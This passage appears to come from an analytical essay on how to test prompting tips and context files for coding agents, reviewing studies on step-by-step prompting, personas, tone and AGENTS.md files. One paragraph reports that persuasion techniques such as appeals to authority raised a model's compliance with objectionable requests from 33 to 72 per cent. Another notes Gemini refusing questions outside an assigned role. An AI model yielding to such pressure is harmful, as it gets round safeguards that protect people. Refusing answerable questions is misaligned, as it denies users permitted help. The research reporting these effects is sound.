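Much of the variation between runs comes from some tasks being harder than others. An arm that happens to get more of the easy tasks will look better. Pairing removes this problem by running both arms on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference when the arms tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In the formula, you subtract twice the covariance between the arms, which measures this tendency, from the expression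 in square brackets.

The more strongly the results of the two arms correlate, the more pairing reduces the number of runs needed. For one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times, the spread of scores implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two runs on the same task. With that correlation, pairing halves the number of runs.

| Success rate without and with the tip | Independent runs per arm | Tasks needed if each arm runs every task once |
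|---|---|---|
| 60% and 62% | 9,300 | 4,700 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 730 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 180 |
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 40 |

These numbers apply only if the tip helps by a similar amount on every task. If it helps on some and hurts on others, the test needs more tasks. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point effect takes about 120 to 200 tasks with three repeats each.

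It is less clear whether to spend a limited budget on more tasks or on more repeats of the same ones. Khatri recommends more tasks and writes that extra repeats barely help. But in the same simulation, going from three to ten repeats on 17 tasks raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13 to 58 per cent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that a model's answers to the same question usually vary more than results vary between questions, so averaging repeated answers makes a comparison much more sensitive. I think both help, but many repeats on a few tasks show only what happens on those tasks.

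Ordinary experience is good enough to detect a large effect. By the same formula, telling a 20 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one takes only about seven runs per arm. The formula is rough for so few runs, but a change that large is hard to miss. Step-by-step prompting for multiplication may have had an effect this large, which would explain how people playing a text adventure could discover it. But no individual working normally will notice the effect of a tip that adds five percentage points.

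### What "no significant difference" means

Suppose a study runs an agent 100 times without a tip and 100 times with it, and counts 60 successes without the tip and 62 with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the tip is ineffective, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 percentage points worse to 16 points better. If the tip raised the success rate from 60 to 70 per cent, a study of this size would fail to produce a statistically significant result about two times in three.

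An equivalence test can support the stronger claim that any effect is too small to matter. You first choose a margin, say five percentage points. You then test separately whether the data rule out a benefit of at least five points and a harm of at least five points. If they rule out both, you can call the two versions equivalent within that margin. You can do both tests at once by checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between minus five and plus five points.

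The study above fails this test because its 90 per cent interval runs from about −9 to +13 points, so it doesn't show whether the tip works. With 1,500 runs per arm and success rates of 60 and 61 per cent, the interval would run from about −2 to +4, and we could reasonably conclude that the tip makes no difference worth caring about. How much such a conclusion rules out depends on the margin. Khatri's equivalence tests for context files, for instance, rule out differences of more than 10 points for one agent and 15 for the other, which leaves room for effects that many developers would want.

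A fair test sets the margin before the results are known, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does in its tests for changes in a model's behaviour. Otherwise it is easy to pick one that the data happen to satisfy.

### Testing a tip step by step

1. Write the tip down word for word, decide where it will go, and change nothing else. Record the model version, the harness release, the other instructions, the tools and their permissions, and any time limit. If the vendor doesn't offer a fixed model version, record the dates.

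2. Choose the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest improvement that would make you adopt the tip. An extra sentence might be worth keeping for three points, while a workflow that doubles the bill might need fifteen. Then work out how many tasks you need. If you can't afford them, it's better to know before you start, and to treat whatever you find as a hint.

3. Fix the tasks before you run anything with the tip. Past changes to your own project are a good source: give the agent the project as it was before the change, with a description of what was wanted. A few trial runs without the tip will show which tasks are useful. Tasks that the agent never solves are unlikely to reveal a modest benefit, and tasks that it always solves can reveal only harm. Don't reuse the trial runs as the baseline, because you chose the tasks partly on the luck of those runs.

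4. Add a third arm with a placebo, a neutral text of the same length and format in the same place. If you are testing a 200-word list of coding rules, the placebo might be 200 words on the history of the project. Comparing the tip with the placebo shows whether its content matters, and comparing it with no text shows whether adding it is worthwhile in practice. No text is certain to be inert, since an irrelevant paragraph might distract the agent and make the tip look good by comparison. Using two or three different placebos reduces that risk.

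5. Run every arm on every task, several times, in random order and over the same period. Start each run in a new conversation with a clean copy of the project. The copies have to be identical. Jarmak had to discard one planned pairing because one arm would have received a modified version of the code under the same task name. It is also worth running the version without the tip against itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does with its models. If the two sets of identical runs differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the test.

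6. Check the results with tests that the agent cannot see. Khatri used the tests that the projects' own developers had written for each change, and deleted the later project history so that the agent could not look up the solution. If people judge the quality of the code, they shouldn't know which arm it came from. You should also check that the tip came into play. In one of Jarmak's candidate tasks, the agent worked for 41 turns without once calling the tool under test, so the task could reveal nothing about that tool. The same happens with a skill that the agent never loads.

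7. Record the cost of every run, including tokens, time and money, whether the run succeeds or fails. If the tip makes the agent work twice as long, compare it with an agent that simply gets a second attempt. The signal for that second attempt has to be one that you would have in real work, such as a failing test of your own, and not the hidden check.

8. Average the repeats for each task, take the difference between the arms, and report the average difference with its confidence interval. Report all the runs and all the tips you tried. If you test ten useless tips at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant difference in one direction or the other. Dividing the threshold by the number of tips, so that each has to pass at 0.5 per cent, brings the overall risk back to about 5 per cent.

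9. Keep the tasks and the scripts, and repeat the test when the model changes or the harness gets a major update.

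## Do popular prompt phrasings work?

Some prompting advice recommends particular words, such as "think step by step" or "you are a world-class physicist", to improve almost any answer. These phrasings are easy to test by adding them to a set of exam questions and counting how many more the model gets right. Researchers have run many of these tests, but nearly all used a model without tools or files. Most also used models from 2023 to 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer ones have since replaced. The results are fairly good evidence of whether a phrasing helped the models of its time, but much weaker evidence of whether it helps agents today.

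### "Think step by step"

Working through a problem in writing, the trick GPT-3's users found in 2020, can help because a model produces its answer one word at a time, with limited computation for each word. Writing out intermediate results gives it more computation in total and lets later words build on earlier ones.

In 2022 Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting by putting worked examples in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues then tried the sentence "Let's think step by step" on 17 models and found that it was enough without the examples. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) puts the average reported improvement at 39.9 per cent for the worked examples and 35.9 per cent for the single sentence.

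By 2023, asking a model to reason before answering already helped only some of the time. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found no overall improvement on abstract reasoning problems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 did better on some of them. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 sometimes didn't reason first when asked to. When a stricter instruction made it do so, its scores matched people's judgements less closely than they had without reasoning.

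In June 2024 Vaugrante and colleagues tried to replicate the effect on newer models. They picked 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks, checked them by hand for errors, and put all 750 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3. The average improvement from "Let's think step by step" was zero. Changes for single pairings of a model and a benchmark ranged from a statistically insignificant gain of 8.7 points to a significant loss of 11.3 points. A set of 150 questions is too small to detect a gain of a few points in one pairing, but the pooled result is based on about 4,500 answers with the sentence and as many without it, which is enough to rule out an improvement anywhere near 36 per cent.

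*Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025), the journal version, adds Vicuna and BLOOM to the models tested. It again reports a general lack of significant differences across nearly all the techniques.

Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the newer models had learned to reason in writing without being asked. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the sentence and 931 with it, but its accuracy hardly changed. Their explanation can't be complete, because GPT-3.5 often did not write out its reasoning by default and still showed no significant gain from the sentence.

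Vendors have since trained "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. For the second report in their Prompting Science series, the Generative AI Labs at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the phrase on models with and without built-in reasoning. According to the Labs' *Research and Insights*, models without it improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20 to 80 per cent longer.

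So the tip used to work and then stopped working, probably because vendors built the technique into their models. By September 2024, OpenAI's documentation warned that asking its newer models to reason step by step may not help and can make them perform worse. Users can't easily notice such a change, because they still get good answers when they add the sentence. They would have to compare those answers with the ones from the plain prompt to see that the sentence no longer helps.

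### Expert personas

Advice to give the model a role spread soon after ChatGPT's release. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that included the formula "Act as a {role}". Also in 2023, Xu and colleagues published a test of a method they called ExpertPrompting, in which a language model judged answers written in an expert role to be better 48.5 per cent of the time. The model compared the quality of the answers rather than checking whether they were correct. When Vaugrante and colleagues measured accuracy, they found a gain of about 1 per cent, which was not significant.

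Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published prompting advice or templates that assign the model an expert role. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth Wharton report, tested whether this helps with difficult factual questions. It used 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The personas included experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

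On the science questions, no expert persona significantly improved any model. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which raised its score by 9.8 points. An odd result like this is not very surprising among dozens of comparisons. On the other benchmark, five expert personas helped Gemini 2.0 Flash (the engineer by 8.9 points), but none helped the other five models. There were also nine significant losses, by the report's count. When given a role in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 11 of 25 attempts per question, usually saying it lacked the expertise.

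The report's subtitle, *Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*, is slightly stronger than its data support. The confidence interval for the young-child result runs from 3 to 16 points, and if the other intervals are about as wide, a persona's benefit of three or four points could easily have gone undetected in any one comparison.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had more questions, 21,575 of them across 27 tasks, and asked first what a persona ought to do. They set three requirements:

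1. An expert in the task's field should do at least as well as the model with no persona.
2. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference.
3. Relevant attributes should have the expected effect, so that a specialist in ancient history does better on a question about Rome than someone with no education.

The study covered nine open models, which anyone can download and run. The first requirement mostly held, since the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. This standard is lenient because a persona with no effect meets it. The third requirement held weakly, as each step towards a more specialised expert added 0.8 percentage points on average. Gains this small are compatible with the Wharton results.

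Models often failed to meet the second requirement. Telling a model its name or favourite colour significantly changed its accuracy in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Some of these changes could be chance, because the measure takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours, but a fall of almost 30 points is too large to be chance. Giving an agent a name and a life story could therefore reduce its accuracy.

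Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with a very short one and 66.3 per cent with a long one. They also compared experts with randomly chosen personas as a control. In models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, almost any persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert did no better than the others. The benefit in those models apparently came from the extra text in the prompt rather than the expertise.

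It is also hard to say which persona is best. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested 41 personas on small open models under 48 combinations of prompt format and randomness setting. The best persona differed between combinations, so a recommendation based on one combination may not hold when the prompt format changes.

### What personas do change

Personas affect the kind of answer a model writes more clearly than they affect its accuracy on exam questions. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini and had another model grade the answers on five-point scales. A simple expert role raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. The overall average barely changed. Roles did slightly better on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology,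 while the plain prompt did better when the user wanted a concept explained.

A role can also help a model take someone else's point of view. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models predicted how hard test questions would be. GPT-4.1 recognised hard questions much better when it took the role of a weak student. But most of the GPT models tended to get worse at recognising easy questions in that role, and the overall effects were mixed and limited, including for GPT-5.

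*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for current users because it includes models released in 2026, though some already have successors. Ji and colleagues took real requests in which users had assigned a role and made a second version of each with the role removed. Both versions included explicit rules that a program could check, such as "no commas", a fixed closing phrase or an exact number of sentences. The table shows how scores changed when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale.

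| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Explicit rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (largest) | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in depth, so the benefit is not universal. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the main judge, the largest Qwen3.5 model, may be biased toward Qwen models. The four Qwen models in the study gained 18 to 20 points in depth, while no other model gained more than 11. Judges from three other companies rescored 200 pairs, and their scores also showed improvements in depth and procedure.

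A program did the checking for the last column, so those losses don't depend on a judge. Longer answers did not explain them either. Compliance fell more for rules about the content of the answer than for rules about its outer structure. A drop of 17 to 30 points from adding a few words is surprisingly large, and it needs replication before anyone relies on the exact figure. But if you give a model strict rules and also tell it to be a senior engineer, it is worth checking whether the role makes it break the rules more often.

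### Politeness and rudeness

Users have heard that they should be polite to a model, and also that they should be rude to it. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that rude prompts often produced worse answers and that extra courtesy didn't reliably produce better ones. But Dobariya and Kumar's *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8 per cent of questions correctly after a very rude opening, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and 80.8 per cent after a very polite one.

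The test had only 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two more correct answers. The difference between very rude and neutral prompts had a p-value of 0.0001, but the calculation treated ten runs on the same 50 questions as the sample, so it could show that the gap recurred on those questions but not that it would appear on others. In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the 50-question test and added one with 570 questions from MMLU (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026, *Mind Your Tone*). *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) again used 570 MMLU questions, this time with an instruction to show the reasoning. All four tests included GPT-4o.

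| GPT-4o, per cent correct | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 2025 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 84.8 |
| 50 questions, 2026 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| 570 questions, 2026 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| 570 questions with written reasoning, 2026 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 |

The four-point advantage for rudeness shrank to 0.4 points in the repeat and did not return on the larger set. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of openings on 1,446 questions with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Rudeness lowered accuracy in some humanities subjects for the GPT and Llama models, but the effects largely disappeared when the team combined results across subjects.

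*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first Wharton report, explains how people on both sides could be describing their experience accurately. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 GPQA questions, asking each question 100 times starting with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times starting with "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o's success rates under the two openings differed by 61 percentage points, and on another they differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 runs per opening, these differences are too large to be run-to-run variation.

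Over all 198 questions, the swings cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, and in at least 51. With two models, that gives six comparisons, and only one was significant. GPT-4o mini got more questions right in at least 51 attempts when the prompt said "please".

The swings on single questions may have little to do with politeness. Any two differently worded prompts might produce swings as large, and comparing two equally polite openings would show whether they do. Either way, someone who tests politeness on one question may find a large, repeatable effect that doesn't predict what happens on the next question.

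### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

The third Wharton report tested popular claims that models do better if you offer them money or threaten them. Wharton Generative AI Labs found no significant improvement from either on difficult benchmarks. Performance on individual questions again varied widely with the prompt, but there was no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

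In one of Dobariya and Kumar's MMLU tests, GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 82.4 per cent with a neutral prompt but 71.2 per cent with a prompt that threatened to destroy it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 70.9 to 60.5 per cent with extravagant flattery. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher with a threatening prompt.

When Kumar and Dobariya told the same models to write out their reasoning, these large losses disappeared. GPT-5-nano scored 86.9 per cent with a threatening prompt and 86.4 per cent with a neutral one, and no model's accuracy varied by more than three points across seven tones. Perhaps writing out its reasoning makes a model less sensitive to the prompt's opening. But the researchers had also rewritten the threats and the flattery, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

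The main result of that second study was that tone changed the length of answers by up to 44 per cent, which matters because vendors charge for output. But the rude opening told the model not to "give any extra text", and the neutral one asked for a single letter, so the study can't separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of asking for a short answer.

The case for emotional appeals comes from a study by Li and colleagues (2023), which added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts and reported a relative improvement of 115 per cent on one group of tasks. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the study had tried eleven sentences and that this figure came from emphasising the one that did best. The averages over all eleven are fairer, and they show an improvement of 4.4 per cent on those tasks and 2.6 per cent over all the study's tasks. In their own test of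 six models, Vaugrante and colleagues found an increase of about 1 per cent, which was not significant.

Social pressure can have a much larger effect on whether a model complies with a request. In another Wharton study, persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority raised the share of objectionable requests that GPT-4o mini complied with from 33 to 72 per cent. Hu and colleagues found that a persona called "Safety Monitor" increased a model's refusals from 53 to 71 per cent of attacks on one benchmark. People who have seen a few emotional words change a model's behaviour may therefore be right about the change but wrong to expect more correct answers.

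### Re-reading and rephrasing

Repeating the question has slightly better support. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and reported average gains of 2.5 to 2.7 per cent when the prompt included the question twice. This may help because a model processes text from left to right, so it can refer back to the whole question as it processes the second copy.

This was the only technique that Vaugrante and colleagues partly replicated. Both Llama 3 models improved significantly, but the other four models did not, including GPT-3.5, for which the original study had reported a benefit. Kumar and Dobariya cite later work by Leviathan and colleagues (2025), who found that repetition improves accuracy in models without built-in reasoning. As with "think step by step", the benefit may shrink in models that already go over the question in their reasoning.

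A related technique, Rephrase-and-Respond, has the model restate the question in its own words before answering. Vaugrante and colleagues included it in the journal version of their replications, where almost none of the techniques produced significant differences. Restating a question can remove an awkward phrase but can't supply a fact the user left out.

### Supplying what the prompt left out

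Instructions that specify what the answer should look like have better support than general encouragement. In the first Wharton report, the clearest effect came from a plain sentence telling the model how to format its answer. That sentence raised the share of questions GPT-4o got right in all 100 attempts by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share by 12.1 points. The number of questions they got right at least 51 times hardly changed, so the instruction made the models more consistent, but the result isn't evidence of greater knowledge.

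For programming, Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, looked for what was missing from prompts that failed. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, about 1,700 small Python tasks and kept the ones that a model got wrong ten times out of ten. They then showed the model the error messages from the tests until it produced working code, and asked it to write a better prompt based on those attempts. The new prompts led to working code at least once in ten fresh attempts for 690 of the 2,369 cases in which a model had always failed.

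Midolo and colleagues compared the old and new prompts by hand and drew up ten guidelines. The most common additions were details of the method, such as a formula or definition (57 per cent of the prompts they analysed), and the exact form of the input and output (44 per cent). Fewer prompts gained examples (24 per cent) or a statement of what must be true of the result (23 per cent). Only 9 per cent gained more forceful wording, such as "must" in place of "should".

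In the study's survey of 50 practitioners, 88 per cent rated the advice on input and output as useful. Many also valued adding examples, though they seldom did so themselves. The study did not test whether developers who follow the guidelines get better code. The models also wrote the new prompts with access to the test errors and a working solution, an advantage developers usually lack. A controlled study would have developers write prompts with and without the guidelines, before anyone has seen the solution.

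Even so, the examples show why this kind of advice could keep working as models improve. One task asked for a function that converts a decimal number to binary. The original prompt didn't mention negative numbers, but the tests expected a minus sign in front of them, and the new prompt stated that requirement. A model can't reliably guess a requirement like that, no matter how carefully it thinks or what role the prompt gives it.

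## Do context files help coding agents finish tasks?

Context files are the usual place to write down what an agent can't guess. The tianpan.co blog post *CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md* (2026) makes the typical case for them. In its example, an agent without one uses npm in a yarn project and, after you correct it, makes the same mistake the next day. The post recommends "a plain Markdown file", and Anthropic and OpenAI give the same advice. People who follow it generally expect the agent to complete more tasks correctly and waste less effort finding its way around the project, and researchers have tested both expectations.

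### The ETH Zurich study

Gloaguen and colleagues used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had a context file. The researchers therefore built a second set, CTXBENCH, from past changes to 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added context files. They narrowed 5,694 changes down to 138 tasks. A coding agent rewrote each task description to make the requirements precise, and wrote tests because most of the changes had none. The researchers then reviewed the tests and edited those for 25 tasks.

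Four agent-model pairs attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file generated by the agent's recommended command. On CTXBENCH, they also attempted each task with the developers' file.

| CTXBENCH tasks solved, per cent | No file | Agent-drafted file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
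| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Average success rates fell slightly with agent-drafted files, by about 2 percentage points on CTXBENCH and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, and rose 2.4 points with developers' files (p = 0.21). All three differences could easily be due to chance.

The developers' files did significantly better than the agent-drafted ones (p = 0.038). However, this was one of four comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after the usual correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. The paper gives the gap as 7 per cent, but its table of success rates shows 4.2 points. The 7 per cent appears to be a relative difference, since 4.2 is about 7 per cent of 57.8, although the paper's 2.4 per cent for developers' files is a difference in points.

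Rough 95 per cent confidence intervals can be estimated from the study's p-values. For developers' files on CTXBENCH, the interval runs from about 1 point worse to 6 points better than no file. For agent-drafted files, it runs from about 6 points worse to 2 points better. So the study gives little reason to expect much benefit from an agent-drafted file, but a developer's file could still add a few points.

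The effect on cost is much clearer. Agent-drafted files raised the average cost of a task by 20 per cent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 per cent on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19 per cent. Much of the increase came from Codex with GPT-5.2, whose average cost per CTXBENCH task rose from $0.38 to $0.57 with an agent-drafted file. For the other three pairings of agent and model, agent-drafted files added between 8 and 22 per cent.

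The extra cost came mostly from extra work. Agents with a context file ran more tests and searched and read more files, largely because they followed the file's instructions. The two OpenAI models also used 10 to 22 per cent more reasoning tokens with drafted files. In the abstract listed by the ICLR conference, Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that "unnecessary requirements from context files make tasks harder". The revised paper presents this only as a hypothesis, which fits the evidence better because success rates barely changed.

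### Why overviews did not help

Most agent-drafted files describe how the project is laid out. Claude Code's drafting prompt warns against listing components that are easy to discover, but a language model judge found an overview in every file Claude Code drafted.

If overviews worked, agents would reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file changed in the project developers' original solution. Context files did not meaningfully lower this number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more steps with a context file, partly because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the harness had already supplied it.

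The overviews may have failed because the agents could read the same information elsewhere. To test this, the researchers drafted the context files and then deleted the projects' other documentation and example code. The drafted files then improved success on CTXBENCH by 2.7 per cent on average and did better than the developers' files. The test left out Claude Code to save money, and a gain this small could be chance. But the result suggests why a developer with a poorly documented project might see a real improvement after running /init.

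### Shorter runs but higher bills

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that context files made an agent more efficient. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time was 28.6 per cent lower (70 seconds, down from 99) and the median number of output tokens was 16.6 per cent lower.

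Part of the conflict with the ETH result comes from measuring different things. A bill covers input tokens as well as output tokens, and input makes up most of an agent's tokens because the harness keeps resending the conversation to the model. With the file, median input tokens rose by 3.4 per cent and the mean fell by 9.7 per cent, but neither change was significant. Since mean input and output both fell, the average bill in these runs probably fell too, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement.

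The tasks also differed in size. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of up to 100 lines in up to five files, while the original changes behind CTXBENCH averaged 119 lines and included one of almost 2,000. Lulla and colleagues also kept only projects whose context file covered coding conventions, architecture and the purpose of the project. A good description of the project may save a larger share of the time on a small task, where most of the work is finding the code to change, but neither study tested this.

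The most important difference in design is that Lulla and colleagues did not score correctness. They checked 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they couldn't tell from this whether it had finished sooner by testing less. The choice of agent probably doesn't explain the conflict, because they used Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and the closest match in the ETH study, Codex with GPT-5.2, had the largest increase in cost.

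### What Khatri's study can rule out

Khatri scored 288 runs of newer models on tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried each task three times without a context file, three times with the project's file in its prompt, and three times with wiki pages it could consult as needed.

| Runs that passed | No file | Whole file | Wiki pages |
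|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Codex | 30 of 51 | 29 of 51 | 27 of 51 |

Khatri's equivalence tests, mentioned earlier, gave a limit of 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex. Khatri also reports that the study could not detect a 10-point effect, and would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57 per cent of the time. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The detection figures come from a simulation of how often a study of this size would detect a given effect, while the limits come from the study's results and depend on how much the difference between conditions varied from task to task.

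The difference a file made varied little across tasks because the agents passed most tasks every time or failed them every time, with or without one. Suppose that 12 of the 15 tasks show no difference, two gain one pass in three attempts, and one loses one. The average gain is about 2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −5 to +10. That interval is narrow mostly because 12 tasks didn't change. A different 15 tasks, with more of them near the limit of the agent's ability, could give a much wider one.

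The limits of 10 and 15 points therefore apply to these tasks and are poor evidence about context files in general, so Khatri calls the result "not a powered equivalence claim". On four tasks chosen because Codex passed them only some of the time, it passed 7 of 12 runs without a file and 5 of 12 with each kind of context. These runs show no benefit from context, and a difference of two runs is too small to show harm.

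Khatri also examined failures in which the agent missed only one to four tests. On a task in opshin, a specialised compiler, the agent learned the relevant rule from the code but applied it wrongly. On another, in Google's Firebase library, the agent's code retried after a login token expired, but the tests required it to refresh the token beforehand. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than information. That seems right for these examples, though a sentence about refreshing tokens early might have solved the second. The project's real context file contained nothing that helped. When Khatri reran both tasks with both agents, the context file never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

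The savings that Lulla and colleagues found did not reappear with Codex. It averaged 32 tool calls in all three conditions, and its running time and output changed by less than 4 per cent.

### Files tuned by testing

Gloaguen and colleagues tested files that an agent had drafted in one go. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) tested whether trial and error could produce better ones. In its procedure, a model invents ten bugs for a project, tries to fix each one in a single reply, judges its attempts and proposes changes to the context file, which may not exceed 3,000 characters. The model repeats this up to five times.

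One study tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each without guidance, with an untuned context file and with a tuned one. The model solved 25.5 per cent of tasks without guidance, 28.3 per cent with the untuned file and 33.0 per cent with the tuned one. The tuned file did best in all four trials, and its lead over each alternative was statistically significant (p < 0.001). This is the strongest positive result for context files so far. But the trials repeated only the agent's runs, not the tuning, so they don't show how much tuned files vary in quality.

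The tuned files helped mainly by getting the agent to produce a usable solution more often. The share of tasks with a solution that the benchmark could run rose from 41.7 to 56.2 per cent. About 59 per cent of those solutions were correct, with no significant difference between conditions. Shepard and Albrecht think the files helped the agent find the right part of the code. In the 31 tasks that the agent solved reliably only with the tuned files, the problem description typically named a user-facing function, but the fix belonged in an internal module.

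They did not test this explanation by removing the lines about file structure, so other parts of the guidance could be responsible. Almost half of the added lines described working habits, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. At least one of the added file paths also looks wrong. The guidance for Django refers to tests under django/core, but Django keeps its tests in a separate top-level directory.

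The benefit depended on the set-up. When the agent could take only 50 steps, it solved 23.4 per cent of tasks with the tuned file and 29.8 per cent with the untuned one, perhaps because it ran out of steps while following the longer procedure. Another small model, Nvidia's Nemotron, solved 28.4 per cent of tasks without guidance but only 13.2 per cent with the files tuned for Qwen. It tended to write about what it would do instead of doing it. Both results come from single trials, but the drop for Nemotron is far too large to be run-to-run variation. Reusing a context file that works well with one model on another could therefore be a mistake.

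Tuning seems to do less for stronger agents. Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, discuss an earlier tuning tool, gskill, which raised a small model's success rate on one project from 24 to 93 per cent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 94.8 per cent of those tasks without gskill and 100 per cent with it. Kozyrev and colleagues suspect that part of the small model's gain came from general instructions that Claude Code's harness already includes but the small model's very simple harness lacked.

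They then built harder tasks from past changes to three projects written in Kotlin, a language used for Android apps and servers, and tuned a file for each project. They call these files skills, but the files worked as context files because the harness supplied them before every task. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 43 of 69 test tasks without a file, 51 with files tuned by a method called GEPA, and 44 with files tuned by a second method, SkillOpt. On the study's main score, which compares runs with and without the file task by task, the average gain was 4.9 points with GEPA and 0.1 points with SkillOpt.

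Eight more tasks out of 69 would be a large improvement if it were real, but no comparison within a single project came close to statistical significance. To reach significance even with all three projects pooled, the tuned file would have had to produce the better result on about two of every three tasks where the runs differed. Kozyrev and colleagues had spent about $2,000 on tuning, and roughly four out of five past changes they examined did not yield a usable task, so few development teams could test their own context file this carefully.

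### Random rules and careful rules

In one test, context files with randomly chosen rules helped a coding agent as much as files with carefully chosen ones. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks that the agent had solved once or twice in three trial runs. The agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks without rules, and 63.8 per cent with either a curated set or rule files drawn at random from GitHub. It solved 58.6 per cent with rules written for the wrong kind of programming. The researchers suggest that any set of rules makes the agent work more carefully.

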